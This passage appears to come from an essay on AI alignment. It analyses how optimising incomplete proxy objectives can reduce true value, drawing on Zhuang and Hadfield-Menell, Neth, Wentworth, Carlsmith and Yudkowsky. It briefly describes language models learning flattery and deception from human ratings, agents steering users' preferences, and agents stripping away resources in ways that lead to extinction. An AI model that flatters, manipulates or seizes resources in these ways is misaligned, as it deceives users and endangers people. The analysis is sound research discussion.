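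One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit of revenue, 3 of quality and about 6.7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 17.4. An agent that maximises only revenue plus quality eventually raises both to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. The total may come close to 20 on the way, because revenue and quality start low.

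In this example, the proxy is right about the final state, where the omitted attributes are zero, and underrates the starting state by about 13.4. Adding 13.4 to every score would make the proxy right about the starting state and wrong about the final one, without changing the agent's behaviour. Where the error occurs therefore depends partly on how we calibrate the proxy.

A better test is whether the proxy ranks familiar options correctly. This proxy fails because it scores a change that adds 1 unit of revenue and removes 2 units of well-being as an improvement, even when everyone involved has seen similar changes and knows they are bad. An agent may take this mistake to an extreme that nobody has seen, but the mistake also occurs in familiar trade-offs.

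Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any level you choose. They assume that, for any given utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility form a compact set. This means roughly that going far enough in any direction either exhausts the available resources or lowers utility below that level. They also assume that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

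### Neth's criticism and repair

Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. His example has two features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and limited resources restrict the agent to states where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a utility of about 6.64. If the proxy includes only x, the agent ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0.

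Whether this is a loss depends on the starting state. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if x and y were both 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both were 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee that optimisation leaves people worse off. The minimum on y limits the damage, while their theorem concerns what would happen if that minimum were low enough.

The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Neth applies an S-shaped function to x + y that keeps all utilities between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The agent still sacrifices beauty in the same way, but the condition now fails.

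He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires at least one omitted feature to be above its minimum in every state with the highest true utility. The agent then can't reach any of these states, because it drives all the omitted features to their minimums. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. This guarantees that optimisation eventually makes things worse than they are now. The example meets Actual Balance if it starts at (3, 3), but not if it starts at (2, 2).

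Both conditions depend only on which states are better than which others, and Actual Balance works even if some pairs of states have no ranking. This is an improvement, but the conclusions are weaker than the claim that value is fragile. They would hold even if only a thousandth of the available value were lost. They also concern the long run and give no estimate of how soon the loss begins.

An omitted feature can be important without being fragile in Yudkowsky's sense. On the recommendation site, ignoring two of the four things its designers care about still leaves 71 per cent of the best possible total. If value were the product of the four amounts instead of their sum, the same final state would be worth nothing. The loss from an omission depends on whether the remaining goods can make up for the missing one.

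As a modest remedy, Neth suggests stopping optimisation when things start to get worse and looking for a better proxy. This is most promising when people are familiar with what is going wrong. They must notice a decline, even if they can't measure it exactly, and the AI system must let them switch it off.

### Feedback and disagreement

Human feedback can also be wrong about everyday cases. Suppose a blunt answer is worth 0.7 to a user and a flattering one 0.5, but people rate the blunt answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.8. A reward model that learns these ratings perfectly will score the flattering answer higher. Neth cites flattery and deception by language models as an example of proxy failure, since the models learn to behave in ways that users like.

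Maier and colleagues describe this as misspecification, where the training objective differs from what its designers want. They distinguish it from misgeneralisation, where a system learns a function that fits its data but goes wrong on other inputs. Their example is a vision system that learned to associate insects with leaves and fails when insects appear on unusual backgrounds. Training it on photographs of insects in other places would help. But if people systematically prefer flattery, even unlimited data on their preferences won't remove the error. Only the insect case fits the claim that fragility concerns unfamiliar options.

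Two people can also disagree about value while agreeing on every fact. Carlsmith gives the example of a classical utilitarian, who counts both happiness and suffering, and a negative utilitarian, who wants only to prevent suffering. Both would help someone in pain, but if each could remake the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian would leave it empty.

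Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a route through San Francisco and Oakland, then split towards opposite ends of the map. People developed these systems to fit the same ordinary judgements, such as that stealing from the poor is bad, so they mostly agree about ordinary cases. Alexander's picture looks like misgeneralisation, since the systems disagree more as cases get further from the ordinary ones.

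The 2ε bound applies to two people's values whether or not either person has made a mistake, so "error" is a misleading word for the gap between them. The negative utilitarian isn't trying to predict what the classical utilitarian would want, and seeing more of the world needn't change either person's mind. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions, but not at a choice of utility function in the same way.

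### When there may be nothing to be wrong about

In Wentworth's hardest case, nothing determines how a person's values apply to states far from their experience. "Within ε of the truth" has no meaning for those states, because there is no true utility for the proxy to approximate.

Suppose a future contains a million identical copies of one mind, all having the same pleasant experience. Someone who cares about happiness may never have had to decide whether this is a million times as good as one copy or no better. Her past judgements fit both answers, and perhaps nothing else about her settles it. Let one extension of her values score this future 1 and another score it 0, while both agree about every familiar option. Any score a proxy gives this future is then at least 0.5 away from one of them. More generally, if two acceptable extensions differ by D at some option, every proxy differs from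 at least one of them by D/2 or more there. Any uniform guarantee that covers both must therefore allow a loss of at least D.

This resembles the problem of two functions that match at every sample. In that problem, the learner lacks information that somebody could in principle obtain, whereas in this case there may be no further information. She would answer if asked, but the wording of the question might determine her answer.

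One response is to use her values on reflection, which could give an answer for every option. But reflection may not lead to a single set of values. Carlsmith notes that human minds, like those of the AI systems Soares worries about, are tangled collections of motives, and the result may depend on the order in which someone resolves the conflicts among them. Someone also has to choose which conditions count as good for reflection, and her present values may not settle that choice either.

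Reflection can be useful even if different routes lead to different results. Suppose the proxy is within ε of the utility function that one route would produce, and every other acceptable route produces a function within D of that one. Then an agent that maximises the proxy loses at most 2ε + 2D, as measured by any of these functions. This is close to the original bound of 2ε when the functions nearly agree. But there is no useful guarantee if they differ widely on options the agent might choose, even if the proxy matches one of them exactly.

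Another approach is to accept that her values only narrow the options to a set of utility functions, and to choose the outcome whose lowest value across that set is highest. If the status quo is worth 0.6 under every function in the set, and the million copies are worth 1 under some and 0 under others, this rule keeps the status quo. It never does worse than the status quo under any of the functions, but it may reject almost everything new, including futures she would have been delighted with.

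People could also leave the question open and decide as they go, but the agent may influence what they decide. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommendation system whose suggestions changed its user's preferences, and found that optimising the measured objective could become harmful even in that setting. An agent that gets credit for satisfying people's eventual values has a reason to steer them towards values that are easy to satisfy.

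Moral realists, who believe there are objective facts about what is good, can say that u has a value everywhere, whether or not anyone's psychology determines it. This makes "within ε of the truth" meaningful again, but the truth might then differ from anything she would endorse, and her judgements about ordinary life may be poor evidence about the truth in very unfamiliar states.

Some claims about fragility make sense even if none of these answers works. Actual Balance only requires comparing today with states where some omitted feature is at its minimum. There may be no fact about how people's values rank two strange utopias, but every reasonable extension of those values could still rank a dead universe below the present. So it can be true that strong optimisation leads somewhere worse than today even if the size of the proxy's error is undefined.

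### Where Yudkowsky's examples belong

Wentworth's account fits some of Yudkowsky's examples better than others. A mind without boredom misjudges familiar choices, such as whether to watch the same film again or do something new. Its preference for endless repetition is an extreme result of an error that testers could find in ordinary life. A mind that doesn't care whether feelings correspond to anything real also makes a mistake about something familiar, since people already know what it is like to be glad of a friendship that turns out to be false.

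The future with no subjective experience is harder to test for. In ordinary life, people who make discoveries are also conscious, so a proxy based on discovery alone could still rank familiar options correctly. The difference would matter only once an agent built minds unlike any we know. Yudkowsky's claim about a slightly mutated definition of happiness may also concern unfamiliar options, if the two definitions agree about all the happiness people have experienced so far.

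Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine a version that relies on resources. They formulate the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and take no position on whether it is true. In the argument they analyse, an agent with an imperfect goal has a reason to take apart almost anything it can use, and people depend on those things. The agent could cause extinction without mistakenly believing that extinction is good, if it gives too little weight to human survival compared with what it gains from the resources.

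That error could be about familiar or unfamiliar options. A goal that leaves people out altogether is already wrong about the most ordinary cases. But Kovarik and colleagues also point out that concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of fundamental physics. An agent could apply them as people do in every case seen so far, then treat something as a living human when nobody else would.
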